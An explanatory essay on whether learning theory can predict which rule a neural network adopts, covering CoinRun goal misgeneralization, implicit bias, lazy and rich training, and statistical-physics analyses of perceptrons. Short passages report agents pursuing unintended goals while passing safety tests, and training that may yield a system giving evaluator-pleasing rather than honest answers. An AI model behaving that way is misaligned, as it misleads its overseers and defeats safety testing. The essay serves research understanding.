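# Can theories of learning predict which rule a neural network will adopt?

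## Why can training data leave the learned rule open?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights step by step until the network's outputs match a set of examples or, in reinforcement learning, until its actions earn a high reward. The trained network follows a rule that gives a response to every possible input, including inputs unlike any in the training data. Usually many rules fit the training data equally well but give different responses to other inputs. Mathematicians and physicists have developed theories for calculating what training will produce in simplified networks. Researchers have not settled whether such theories can identify, before training, the rule a network will adopt. The question matters for AI safety because developers train systems on one set of situations and then use them in others.

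### The CoinRun experiment

CoinRun is a simple platform video game in which a character starts at the far left of a level, avoids obstacles and monsters, and earns a reward only by reaching a single coin. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play it from the screen image, using 100,000 computer-generated levels and 200 million time steps. The levels varied widely, but the coin was always at the far right end. When the researchers moved the coin to random, reachable places, the agent still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, collecting the coin only when it was in the way.

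Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and put numbers on it. Over 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins, their trained agent got the coin 59.13% of the time. That looks respectable until one sees their baseline, a script that merely cycles between moving right, jumping right and moving down and right. The script got the coin 55.50% of the time. Better dodging of monsters and pits could plausibly account for the remaining 3.63 points, and in one level the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. (The rates differ a good deal from those in the original graph, which used a different baseline.)

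Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) ran a cleaner check in *Goal Misgeneralization* by making the coin invisible. The agent's average reward over 1,000 episodes hardly changed, so seeing the coin can have had little effect on where the agent went.

Even "go to the end of the level" was a slightly wrong description of what the agent had learned. In a later version of their paper, Koch and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept moving right. The training method also produces a second component, the critic, which estimates how much reward lies ahead. The critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and the presence of a visible coin there made no discernible difference. One training run had therefore produced two unintended rules, "move right" in the component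 that chooses actions and "be at the wall" in the critic.

The agent could have learned to seek the coin, but the original levels gave coin-seeking no advantage over running right. When Koch and colleagues placed the coin at random in between 2% and 11% of the training levels, the agent ran past it less often as the share rose. Shah and colleagues found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level later found coins placed anywhere in the level.

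### Two cues that always agree

Rules are *data-consistent* if they give the same answers on all the training data and different answers on some other inputs. "Get the coin" and "get to the far right" are data-consistent rules for the original CoinRun levels. A learner's *inductive bias* is whatever in its architecture, starting weights or training method makes it more likely to adopt one such rule than another.

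A very small case shows why the data cannot do this job alone. Let every input consist of two cues, a and b, each equal to +1 or −1, and let the correct label be +1 or −1 as well. In training, both cues always equal the label. The learner therefore sees only two kinds of input: (+1, +1) with the label +1, and (−1, −1) with the label −1. The mixed inputs (+1, −1) and (−1, +1) never occur. A rule has to answer something on each of them, and with two possible answers on two inputs there are four rules that fit the training data perfectly:

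- follow cue a;
- follow cue b;
- answer +1 only if both cues are +1;
- answer +1 if at least one cue is +1.

A million more examples of the same kind would eliminate none of the four. Probability theory gives the same result in a more general form. By Bayes' rule, the odds between two rules after seeing the data are

P(rule a | data) / P(rule b | data) = [P(rule a) / P(rule b)] × [P(data | rule a) / P(data | rule b)].

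Both rules assign the same probability to every label that occurs in training, so the last factor equals 1 however many examples there are, and the odds after training are the same as before. For example, suppose a learner computes the weighted sum w₁a + w₂b and answers with its sign. The two cues, a and b, are equal on every training input, so the examples constrain only w₁ + w₂. The learner's answer on the input (+1, −1) is the sign of w₁ − w₂, which the examples don't constrain.

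Adding examples in which the cues disagree would help. If the cues disagree in a fraction ε of inputs, the chance that n independent examples include no disagreement is (1 − ε)ⁿ. When ε is 2%, this chance falls to about 5% after 150 examples. When ε is 0, it stays at 100% for every n, as it did for the CoinRun agent trained on 100,000 levels.

More natural features can also leave the rule open. Shah and colleagues describe an assistant that learns to book flights from the past choices of a user, Alice. In both training examples, Alice picks the only non-stop flight, which is also a night flight. If the assistant scores flights by price, stops and night travel, the weights −1, −5 and −3 match both her choices and her real tastes. The weights 1, −5 and 2 match her choices equally well, but would lead the assistant to look for expensive night flights.

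Training data can leave the rule open even when the candidate rules agree on it only approximately. Shah and colleagues trained an agent in a small grid world to collect apples, which earned a reward, and avoid monsters, with shields available as protection. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were present for almost all of that time. In test episodes of 200 steps, the agent kept gathering shields after most of the monsters were gone, and it collected fewer apples than an agent trained on the long episodes. Training did provide evidence against preferring shields, since apples earned a reward and shields never did, but the preference reduced the reward too little over 25 steps for training to remove it.

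The information missing from the training data can be very small. Armstrong and colleagues ran their own algorithm on unrewarded images from levels with moved coins, and it produced two candidate reward functions, one for each interpretation of the game's goal. A human could choose between them by looking at two pictures. That choice supplies one bit of information, which the original training data could not supply. After 100,000 further steps of training on the chosen function, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of the levels. The algorithm is proprietary. The agent also gained practice on the new levels, so the improvement does not measure the value of that bit alone.

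### Fresh samples and disagreements

Most learning theory studies the error a trained network makes on fresh samples, meaning new inputs from the same source as the training data. This error matters, and *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game CoinRun to evaluate how well agents generalize in this sense, with a generator that can supply as many levels as needed. An agent that has memorized its training levels fails on new ones, but an agent that runs right and dodges well passes, because the coin is at the right in those levels.

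In the two-cue example, all four rules have zero error on fresh samples from the training source, so a bound on this error cannot distinguish them, however tight it is. The rules differ on the mixed inputs, which have probability zero under the training source. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls game levels of this type "distinguishing levels". Its agents did well on non-distinguishing levels but often pursued the wrong target on distinguishing ones.

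Goal misgeneralization is the version of this problem that concerns agents. An agent misgeneralizes its goal if it keeps its abilities in new situations but pursues a goal that only coincided with the intended one in training. Armstrong and colleagues define this in terms of rewards. An agent misgeneralizes the intended reward R if there is another reward R′ such that its behaviour is close to optimal for both R and R′ in the training environments, but only for R′ in the new environments. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, distinguish this from goal misspecification, in which the developers state the goal badly to begin with. In CoinRun the reward was correct throughout. Bengio and colleagues also point out that the agent can behave as intended during safety testing, which follows if the tests resemble the training data.

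An agent that moves aimlessly also misses the coin, so we need a way to tell whether an agent has kept its abilities. Koch and colleagues propose comparing two explanations of an agent's path: that it came from a policy pursuing some goal, or that it came from a "device", a fixed table that maps the immediate observation to a move. They tested this on artificial paths in a 20-by-20 grid. Paths that led reliably to the goal's old location got a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, while paths that wandered at random until they reached a memorized route got 0.0674. The researchers acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

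Shah and colleagues use a looser criterion that covers any learning system, including language models. In their sense, a model has a goal if its behaviour can be viewed as performing some task well, even if nothing inside the model represents that goal. They also require that the model be capable of the intended task in the new setting, which they judge by whether a little tuning brings the ability out. They gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten example dialogues, each with exactly two unknowns, in which the model asks for the unknown values and then evaluates an expression. Given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, Gopher asked what 6 was before answering. The ten examples were consistent with both "ask for the unknowns" and "always ask something first".

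Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, consider an AI system that answers questions about things its developers cannot observe. In their running example, the developers have measurements of temperature, rain and wind, and want to know whether the sun was shining. An honest system would report its best estimate, but training could instead produce one that gives whatever answer the evaluators would mark as correct. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy that works through feedback and depends only on the system's behaviour is certain to produce the honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. The theorem does not establish how likely an honest system is, and one could still be the usual result, depending on the inductive bias.

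### Explanations after the fact

Inductive biases are hard to guess. Koch and colleagues suggest that their CoinRun agent learned to run right because that policy is simple to state in terms of actions. They also list circumstances that should favour an unintended goal: it is simpler than the intended one, it brings more frequent feedback, or it is easier to predict from what the agent sees. These suggestions are sensible, but without a common scale for comparing them, we cannot tell what happens when they conflict. In another of their experiments, the agent learned to find a yellow gem in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow star and a red gem. It almost always chose the star, following colour over shape. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) reports other maze experiments in which shape usually outweighed colour, and either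 result would be easy to explain once known.

In 2022 Shah and colleagues wrote that goal misgeneralization does not predict which of two goals training will yield, only that both are possible. They hoped that a better understanding of inductive biases would make that prediction possible. Four years later Brown and Young still found no principled understanding of how an agent's training history determines its behaviour in new environments, though they offered a predictive method for their own mazes.

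The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has made this gap part of its research agenda. AISI's *Learning Theory* notes that infinitely many functions can match a training set and diverge elsewhere. The learner's biases determine which one it adopts, and the agenda traces these biases to design choices such as the optimiser, the architecture, the order of the data and the way text is split into tokens. It describes most current explanations of failures on unfamiliar inputs, such as the claim that a model learned a brittle shortcut, as "post-hoc stories". AISI wants "quantitative theories that could have predicted failure in advance". It asks for the simplest artificial settings in which such a failure is the most probable outcome, and for an estimate of how much the outcome depends on the random starting weights. If it depends heavily on them, the best possible forecast for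 a single network is a probability for each rule. AISI reports £27 million for alignment research and counts learning theory among the fields of its first 60 grants.

### Four tests for a forecast

An *advance prediction* is a forecast made from the data, the architecture and the training settings alone, without fitting any constant to trained networks. Few theories fully meet that standard, and four questions help establish how close a theory comes.

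1. **Does the theory derive the candidate rules, or does someone have to name them in advance?** The CoinRun researchers had the coin and the end of the level in mind, and the agent ran through the wall. A theory that only ranks the candidates it receives cannot warn of one that nobody thought of.

2. **Does the theory contain constants fitted to trained networks?** A fitted theory can be useful, for instance if its constants come from small networks and the forecast concerns a large one. But some of its accuracy then comes from having watched networks choose, and it may fail where the constants change.

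3. **Did anyone check the forecast on inputs where the rules disagree?** Accuracy on fresh samples is no substitute, as the four rules for the two cues all score 100%. The check has to use mixed cues or moved coins.

4. **How large and realistic was the system?** One can work out the two-cue learner on paper. The CoinRun agent has a deep network that reads pixels, and it influences its own training data by the way it plays. Language models pass through several stages of training on text that nobody has read in full, where even listing the cues that always agree would be a research project.

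## What decides between two rules in the simplest networks?

Take again the learner that answers with the sign of a weighted sum of two inputs, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Suppose it trains on two examples, the input (2, 1) with the label +1 and the input (−2, −1) with the label −1. For the weighted sum to equal the label, both examples require 2w₁ + w₂ = 1, and infinitely many pairs of weights solve this equation.

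The standard training method is gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the error fastest. If the error is the squared difference between output and label, we can calculate exactly which pair of weights training will produce.

### Directions that the data leave alone

For an input x with the label y, the squared error (w·x − y)² has the gradient 2(w·x − y)x with respect to the weights w. Since 2(w·x − y) is a number, each example can only move the weights along its own input, and several examples together can only move them along some combination of the training inputs. Training therefore never changes the part of the starting weights that is perpendicular to all the training inputs.

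In the example, both inputs lie on the line through (0, 0) and (2, 1). A learner that starts at (0, 0) moves along this line until it reaches (0.4, 0.2), where 2w₁ + w₂ = 1. Of all the pairs that fit, this one has the smallest sum of squares, even though the training method doesn't penalize large weights. Researchers call this preference *implicit bias*, meaning the part of the inductive bias that comes from the training algorithm.

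The two cues conflict on the input (−1, 3), where the first is negative and the second is positive. A learner with weights (0.4, 0.2) outputs −0.4 + 0.6 = +0.2, so it follows the second cue. But this result depends on the starting weights. Training doesn't change w₁ − 2w₂, because the direction (1, −2) is perpendicular to (2, 1). A learner that starts at (0.2, 0) ends at (0.44, 0.12) and also fits both examples perfectly, but it outputs −0.08 on the conflict input and so follows the first cue.

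If the starting weights come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, about 26% of the trained learners will answer negatively on (−1, 3). Someone who knows only this distribution can predict the percentage, and could predict each learner's answer with certainty if they also knew its starting weights. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020) note in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* that ordinary linear regression trained in this way always ends at the fit nearest its starting point.

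### Same rules, different weights

Another network can represent the same weighted sums and still learn a different one. In the "diagonal" network that Woodworth and colleagues analyse, the output is β₁x₁ + β₂x₂, and each effective weight is a difference of two squares, βᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ². The underlying weights uᵢ and vᵢ all start at the same value α, so the effective weights start at zero. Before training, this network therefore gives the same outputs as the plain learner that starts at (0, 0).

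The difference lies in how the weights grow. The gradient for uᵢ is proportional to uᵢ itself, so uᵢ grows like savings under compound interest. The first input is twice as large as the second, which doubles its rate of interest. Solving the equations for the two training examples gives

β₁ = 2α² sinh(2ν) and β₂ = 2α² sinh(ν),

where sinh(ν) = (e^ν − e^−ν)/2 and ν is the error signal that has built up over training. Growth stops when 2β₁ + β₂ = 1.

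If α is large, a small ν is enough to fit the training data. For small values sinh(ν) is close to ν, so β₁ is about twice β₂ and the network ends near (0.4, 0.2), like the plain learner. If α is tiny, ν has to become large, where sinh grows exponentially and β₁ becomes much larger than β₂. As α approaches zero, the weights approach (0.5, 0), the fit with the smallest sum of absolute values. These weights give −0.5 on the conflict input, so the diagonal network decides it the opposite way from the plain learner, even though both fit the training data perfectly.

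Woodworth and colleagues proved a formula that covers everything between these limits. They assume that the steps are infinitesimally small and that training reaches a perfect fit. Among all the weights that fit, the network then ends at those with the smallest value of

Q(β) = α² Σᵢ q(βᵢ/α²), where q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z·arcsinh(z/2).

For small z, q(z) is close to z²/4, so a large α makes Q behave like a sum of squares. For large z, q(z) grows like |z| log |z|, and as α shrinks Q comes to rank solutions by their sum of absolute values. Applied to the two training examples, the formula gives these results:

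| Starting size α | Final weights | Output on (−1, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.400, 0.199) | +0.20 |
| 0.5 | (0.405, 0.189) | +0.16 |
| 0.25 | (0.429, 0.142) | −0.004 |
| 0.1 | (0.467, 0.067) | −0.27 |
| 0.01 | (0.496, 0.007) | −0.48 |

The network adopts one rule when α is below about 0.25 and the other when it is above. This is fully an advance prediction, and nobody has to supply the candidate rules, but the system is very small.

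### Lazy and rich training

The top and bottom rows of the table also differ in how much the underlying weights change during training. With α = 1, no weight changes by more than about a tenth, while with α = 0.01, u₁ grows seventyfold. Training is *lazy* if it barely changes the network's internal features and *rich* if it reshapes them. A network in lazy training behaves like regression with a kernel, which is a measure of similarity between inputs. The architecture and starting weights fix this kernel before training begins.

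In a two-layer diagonal network, the lazy limit is easier to reach than the rich one. Woodworth and colleagues show that a moderately large α brings the network very close to the lazy limit, while the rich limit can require an exponentially small α. Training from such a small α is very slow, because the gradient approaches zero as the weights do. Three or more layers make the rich limit much easier to approach. Extra width favors the lazy regime, so a wide network can be lazy even if its individual starting weights are small. In Woodworth and colleagues' experiments with deep nonlinear networks, the usual starting weights put the network right at the edge of the lazy regime. Neither simple limit applies there, which makes it harder to predict which rule the network will adopt.

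The relative sizes of the starting weights can also matter. If the second input's weights start at less than about 82% of the size of the first input's, the general version of the formula gives a negative output on (−1, 3) even when α is very large. As α goes to zero, these relative sizes stop making a difference.

In ordinary regression, gradient descent finds the fit whose weights are nearest to its starting point. Woodworth and colleagues found that assuming the same for the underlying weights of the diagonal network gives the right answer in both limits but the wrong formula in between, so predicting the intermediate cases requires solving the training dynamics.

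The outcome also depends on the error measure. Squared error falls to zero once the outputs equal the labels, and training then stops. The error measures common in classification never quite reach zero, so the weights keep growing. According to *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (2020), such training reaches the rich solution from any starting scale if it continues for long enough. A forecast for a classifier therefore depends on when training will end.

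### Which cue comes first

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the training of networks in which all units are linear and each connects to every unit in the next layer. With one hidden layer, the output is W₂W₁x, where x is the input and W₁ and W₂ are the weight matrices. Since W₂W₁ is itself a matrix, the hidden layer doesn't let the network compute anything new, but it changes the course of training considerably.

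Saxe and colleagues break the relation between inputs and outputs down into modes. A mode pairs a pattern in the inputs with a pattern in the outputs, and its strength s measures how strongly the two go together in the training data. (Mathematically, the strengths are the singular values of the input-output correlation matrix.) If u is the amount of a mode that the network has picked up so far, then

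τ du/dt = 2u(s − u),

where τ is the inverse of the learning rate. While u is small, growth is proportional to u and hardly visible. It then accelerates, and it levels off as u approaches s. Starting from u₀, the full course is the S-shaped curve

u(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/u₀).

The time a network needs to learn a mode is roughly proportional to 1/s, where s is the mode's strength, so it learns the strongest mode first. If two modes have strengths 2 and 1 and both start at 0.001, the weaker one is only about 4% learned when the stronger one is half learned.

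A network without a hidden layer shows no such order. Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024) compare the two formulas in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*. In the single-layer network, how fast a mode is learned depends on how much the input pattern varies, not on how well that pattern predicts the output. If all input patterns vary equally, all modes reach the halfway point at the same time.

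The exact solution requires uncorrelated inputs of equal variance and starting weights that line up with the modes. Saxe and colleagues compared it with simulations that started from small random weights, using 32 input patterns with 1,000 output features arranged in a tree-like hierarchy. The predicted and simulated curves agreed well. The curves of a nonlinear network with tanh units looked similar, though Saxe and colleagues warned that this similarity probably depends on the task. *Exact learning dynamics of deep linear networks with prior knowledge* (Braun, Dominé and colleagues, 2022) later extended the solution to a broad class of starting weights, including those left over from a previous task.

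The mode a network learns first does not always determine its final rule. When the inputs vary in every direction, only one linear map fits the data, and a network with enough hidden units eventually learns that map whichever mode it learned first. Braun and colleagues found that networks with small and with large random starting weights converged to the same input-output function but to different internal features. In that setting, the order of learning affects the final rule only if training stops early or the hidden layer is too small, since a linear network with N hidden units retains only the N strongest modes.

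Cues that always agree, however, never appear as separate modes. In the two-weight example, the data contain a single mode, whose input pattern is (2, 1). A fully connected linear network with tiny starting weights learns this pattern as a whole and ends at (0.4, 0.2), just like the plain learner. The diagonal network ended at (0.5, 0) because its wiring keeps the two inputs separate, so the weight on the larger input eliminated the error before the weight on the smaller one could grow much. According to Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025), in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, diagonal networks generally favour solutions that use few inputs, while fully connected linear networks favour solutions with few modes. Because both networks train in the rich regime, predicting the rule requires knowing the architecture as well as the regime.

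A network may learn a less useful cue first. Suppose two uncorrelated cues help to predict a label. The first has a covariance of 2 with the label and a variance of 8, and the second has a covariance of 1 and a variance of 1. A deep linear network learns the first cue sooner because its covariance is larger. But using a cue reduces the mean squared error by its covariance squared divided by its variance, which is 0.5 for the first cue and 1 for the second. *Balancing Multi-modal Sensor Learning via Multi-objective Optimization* (2025) reports this effect, which it calls "superficial modality preference", in a small network that combines two sensors. The network learned to use one sensor first, although the other reduced the error more.

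A network may learn to give every input the average label before it learns any cue. Many networks have bias terms, adjustable constants that they add regardless of the input, which act like an extra input that is always on. Rubruck and colleagues prove that, for suitably symmetric data, the resulting constant mode is the strongest, so the network learns the average label first. They saw the same phase in convolutional networks classifying images and in people who practised a category task over three days. It also appeared in networks without bias terms when the inputs were correlated with each other.

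### Learning in stages

Linear networks cannot represent most interesting rules, so it matters whether any of these results also hold for nonlinear networks. The best sign that they might is a stepped training curve, in which the error stays flat for a long time, drops suddenly and goes flat again. The flat stretches occur near saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the error can still fall in some directions.

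Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, explain the steps for a wide range of networks. They show that any resting point of a small network is also a resting point of a larger network of the same type, for example with the extra units set to zero. They also show that if some units are silent or duplicate each other, they stay that way under exact gradient descent, so the network behaves like a smaller one until something disturbs it. Training from small weights can then proceed in rounds. In each round, the network leaves a saddle by bringing one or a few more units into use, improves quickly, and gets stuck near the next saddle, where it performs about as well as a network with that many units can.

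This defines "simple" for each architecture. A rule is simple if a network can express it with few units, which may be hidden neurons, convolutional kernels or attention heads. For a network of ReLU units, which output zero for negative sums and the sum itself otherwise, a simple function has few kinks.

Zhang and colleagues trace the rounds in linear networks to the data, where some modes are stronger than others, and the rounds in linear self-attention to the random starting weights. Linear self-attention is a simplified version of the mechanism that language models use to relate words to each other. In it, the unit with the largest starting weights grows much faster than the others, which remain near zero. Simulations confirmed the resulting predictions. Making all the modes equally strong removed the later plateaus in linear networks but only shortened them in self-attention. Adding units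 shortened the plateaus in self-attention but had little effect in linear networks.

The theory also indicates where it should fail. Networks with large random starting weights generally do not learn in these rounds, and tanh networks probably don't either. Linear networks with a single output skip the rounds because one unit can already express every rule available to them. The analysis of movement between saddles covers two-layer networks and is partly heuristic. For deep ReLU networks, Bantzis and colleagues have proved results about the first escape, from the saddle at zero, during which a single direction comes to dominate the deeper layers. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) still described establishing the whole sequence in deeper networks as an open problem.

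If a simple rule fits all the training data, a network that learns in this way has no remaining error to push it towards a more complex one. An older experiment, reported in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), is consistent with this. Networks were trained on data in which every feature predicted the label perfectly. They still performed perfectly when the complex features were scrambled, but fell to about chance when the simplest one was. However, the experimenters had decided in advance which feature was simplest. A theory that counts units could in principle be used to identify it, but nobody knows how many units each possible rule requires for natural images.

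### Same or different?

In *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, Tong and Pehlevan (2025) applied the distinction between lazy and rich training to an abstract rule. Their network receives two symbols, each a list of d random numbers, and has to judge whether they are the same. All its training pairs come from a fixed set of L symbols, so it could learn either what sameness is or facts about those particular symbols that happen to give the right answers. The network is then tested on new symbols, where these two solutions can give different answers.

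The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units. Tong and Pehlevan first construct a solution by hand to see how the weights could implement the abstract rule. Each hidden unit has one set of weights for the first symbol and another for the second. The two sets are identical in units that push the output toward "same", and one is the negative of the other in units that push it toward "different". When the symbols match, the contributions inside a "different" unit cancel and it outputs zero, whatever the symbol is. When they don't match, both types of unit respond, so the "different" units need to have a larger effect on the output.

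Their theory says that rich training finds this arrangement. They prove it for a modified network with squared units, fixed output weights and unlimited data. For the ReLU network they use a heuristic approximation, from which they estimate that the "different" votes end up about 1.5 times as heavy as the others. This leads to a formula for the accuracy on new symbols,

accuracy ≈ ½ + ½ Φ(√(2(L² − L) / (13(π − 2)))),

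where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and L is at least 3. It gives about 91% for three training symbols and 97% for five. The length d of the symbols does not appear in it. In simulations, the accuracy of richly trained networks matched the formula closely and did not change with d.

Lazy training cannot produce the matched weights, because the hidden units hardly change. The network can still detect statistical traces of sameness. For instance, the sum of the numbers in a matching pair has twice the variance of the sum for a non-matching pair. Such traces become harder to detect as d grows. Tong and Pehlevan prove that the error of a very wide lazy network is at most of order exp(−L/d²), so a number of training symbols proportional to d² is enough. This upper bound doesn't prove that the network needs that many, but the simulations followed the same quadratic pattern, and lazy networks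 often needed hundreds or thousands of symbols. When the symbols were very noisy, lazy networks tended to do better than an ideal observer who assumes that only the training symbols exist, so they were not simply memorizing those symbols.

The result is similar for transitive equivalence, a related task in which a network learns that A goes with B and B with C, and must then judge whether A goes with C. *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* (2024) reports that lazy networks failed this task, as its theory predicted, and that rich ones succeeded. The regime mattered much less on two other tasks in the paper, symbolic addition and a task in which context determines the answer, where the theory of lazy networks also described the rich networks well.

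Tong and Pehlevan then tested the same simple type of network on images, repeating each experiment six times. In one task, the network compared two patterns of black and white pixels placed at random in an image, normally 25 by 25 pixels. Richer networks needed fewer training patterns to handle new ones, and a rich network remained perfect as the images grew, while lazier ones got worse. Another task used 18 pentominoes, which are shapes made of five joined squares. Two counted as the same if one was a rotation of the other. Richer networks again needed fewer training shapes, although even they lost some accuracy on larger images. The researchers who introduced this task in 2016 had found that a network of this type did no better than chance unless it received a special sequence of lessons. With sufficiently rich training, Tong and Pehlevan's network did not need those lessons.

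The last task used photographs from CIFAR-100, a collection of 60,000 small images in 100 classes. The network had to decide whether two photographs belonged to the same class, and the test used classes absent from training. To make this feasible, it received features from another network that had already trained on a separate image collection. Richer training helped here as well, up to a point, but the richest network did worst. Tong and Pehlevan suspect that it overfitted the limited set of images. Their formula applies to random symbols, so it could not have predicted this, and they recommend tuning richness by experiment. They report the best test score each network reached at any time during training, which somewhat inflates their accuracies.

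## How does statistical physics calculate what a network learns?

The results so far came from following a network's weights through training, which quickly becomes unmanageable as networks grow. Physicists can't track every molecule in a gas either, so they calculate what nearly all possible arrangements of the molecules have in common. In 1987 and 1988 the physicist Elizabeth Gardner applied this approach to neural networks. She considered all the weight settings that fit the training data and calculated what a typical one does.

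### Counting the students that fit

In these calculations, a *student* network is usually trained to reproduce labels generated by a fixed *teacher* network. The standard example is the perceptron, which has no hidden layer and outputs the sign of a weighted sum of its N inputs. The inputs and the teacher's weights are random, and the student is trained on P labelled examples. The *Gardner volume* is the fraction of all possible weight settings that label every example correctly.

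If all weight settings are equally likely before training, the probability of a rule is proportional to the number of settings that implement it. The odds between two rules that fit the data equally well are then the ratio of these numbers. Weighting all settings equally is itself an assumption about the inductive bias, because gradient descent may favour some of the settings that fit the data over others.

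The volume also depends on which examples the student happens to receive, and a simple average over training sets is misleading. Suppose that each new example leaves either 90% or 10% of the remaining volume, with equal probability. After 20 examples the average volume is about one millionth. But a typical sequence contains ten examples of each kind and leaves only about 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹, so a few unusual sequences dominate the average. Physicists therefore average the logarithm of the volume, using an identity known as the replica trick:

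⟨ln Z⟩ = lim (⟨Zⁿ⟩ − 1)/n as n → 0,

where Z is the volume and the angle brackets denote an average over training sets. Lucibello and Malatesta (2025), in *Statistical Mechanics of Artificial Neural Networks*, work through the calculation for a perceptron whose weights are all +1 or −1. For a whole number n, Zⁿ counts groups of n students that all fit the same training set. Averaging over the random inputs removes the individual weights from the formula and leaves only overlaps, which measure how similar two sets of weights are. There is one overlap R between a student and the teacher, and another, q, between two students. When N is very large, a single combination of R and q accounts for almost the whole volume, so a sum over 2ᴺ weight settings becomes a search for the best values of a few numbers. Such numbers are called *order parameters*. The last step is to let n go to zero, which requires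 a guess about how the n students relate to each other. The simplest guess is that every pair has the same overlap.

That guess fails for a perceptron with ±1 weights when the labels are random, so that there is no teacher. It predicts that the perceptron can fit up to 1.27 examples per weight, which is impossible because N such weights hold only N bits. A corrected calculation from 1989 gave 0.833, and mathematicians proved this value in 2024.

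When there is a teacher whose weights come from the same distribution as the student's, q equals R, because nothing in the data distinguishes the teacher from any other network that fits. Two students picked at random from those that fit the data therefore disagree with each other about as often as each disagrees with the teacher.

### From overlap to error

For two perceptrons with ±1 weights, the overlap R is the share of weights that match minus the share that don't. It is 1 for identical perceptrons and about 0 for unrelated ones. More generally, R is the cosine of the angle θ between the two lists of weights.

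Each perceptron divides the space of inputs into two halves, with a flat boundary perpendicular to its weights. If the weights are at an angle θ to each other, so are the boundaries, and the two perceptrons disagree only on inputs that fall in the two wedges between them. Random inputs are equally likely to point in any direction, so the probability of a disagreement is 2θ/2π, or

error = arccos(R)/π.

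An overlap of 0.9 gives an error of about 0.14, so a student with ±1 weights mislabels about 14% of new inputs when 5% of its weights are wrong.

### A jump to the teacher's rule

Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992), in *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples*, analysed noisy training, which can produce a student that makes mistakes on the training examples. The probability of producing a particular student with E such errors is proportional to e^(−E/T), where T is called the temperature. At a higher temperature, errors reduce this probability less.

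The calculation becomes simple when the temperature and the sample complexity P/N are both very large. Only their ratio, a = (P/N)/T, then matters. With so many examples for each weight, the share of training examples that a student gets wrong is practically the same as its error on new inputs, so E is close to P·arccos(R)/π. A low overlap therefore reduces a student's probability, but far more students have a low overlap than a high one. Their number grows like e^(N·H), where H is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p = (1 + R)/2:

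H = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

Combining the two effects gives the *free energy* per weight,

f(R) = a·arccos(R)/π − H.

The total probability of all students with overlap R is proportional to e^(−N·f(R)). When N is large, the student almost certainly has the overlap that minimizes f.

The perfect student, with R = 1, makes no errors, but there is only one of it, so its free energy is 0. The free energy can also have a minimum at a lower overlap, where a = π√(1 − R²)·artanh(R). Solving this equation gives the following values:

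| a | Overlap R at the imperfect minimum | Error on new inputs | Free energy (perfect student: 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.32 | 39% | −0.245 |
| 1.5 | 0.50 | 33% | −0.062 |
| 1.7 | 0.58 | 30% | +0.001 |
| 2.0 | 0.73 | 24% | +0.083 |

Near a = 1.70, the perfect student becomes more probable than the imperfect ones, and the most probable error drops from 30% to zero. Such an abrupt change is called a *phase transition*.

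For example, a student with 100 weights has exactly one weight setting that matches the teacher completely and about 2 × 10²¹ that match it in 79 weights, an overlap of 0.58. At a = 1.70, each of these 79-weight matches is about 2 × 10²² times less probable than the perfect setting because of its errors. Together with the settings that match in slightly more or slightly fewer weights, they have about the same total probability as the perfect setting. With a little more data or a little less noise, the perfect setting becomes more probable than all of them combined.

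The overlap jumps to 1 rather than climbing gradually, because nearly perfect students make surprisingly many errors. A student with one wrong weight in 10,000 mislabels about 0.6% of inputs. Students this close to the teacher are too few to offset their errors, so as R approaches 1, the free energy rises before it falls again.

Seung and colleagues found a discontinuous change from poor to perfect generalization in networks of this type. *Phase Transitions of Neural Networks*, which takes its results from their work, puts the change at a = 1.69, and the equation above gives 1.696. The imperfect minimum exists until a = 2.08. Between these two values, training that changes the weights gradually can get stuck with an imperfect student, although the perfect one is more probable. *Learning Curves in Large Neural Networks*, an earlier paper by Seung and others, tested approximate formulas for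 these perceptrons in computer simulations. The formulas were accurate at high temperatures and predicted the general behavior correctly at low ones.

### When no training errors are allowed

At zero temperature, only students that fit every example remain. The perceptron with ±1 weights then jumps to the teacher's rule at 1.245 examples per weight, according to Lucibello and Malatesta. No method could identify the rule with less than one example per weight, since each label supplies at most one bit and the teacher's N weights contain N bits. Below the 1.245 threshold, exponentially many other students also fit the data, and almost all of them generalize imperfectly.

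The replica calculation is not a proof, but Haussler, Kearns and colleagues prove a weaker result with a more elementary argument in *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics*. They group the students by their error ε on new inputs. A student with error ε gets all P examples right with probability (1 − ε)ᴾ, and multiplying this by the number of students with that error gives the expected number that fit all the examples. Above 1.448 examples per weight, the expected number of such students other than the teacher goes to zero as N grows. The result covers any training method that fits all the examples. Exhaustive computer searches with up to 32 weights were consistent with the lower replica value of 1.245.

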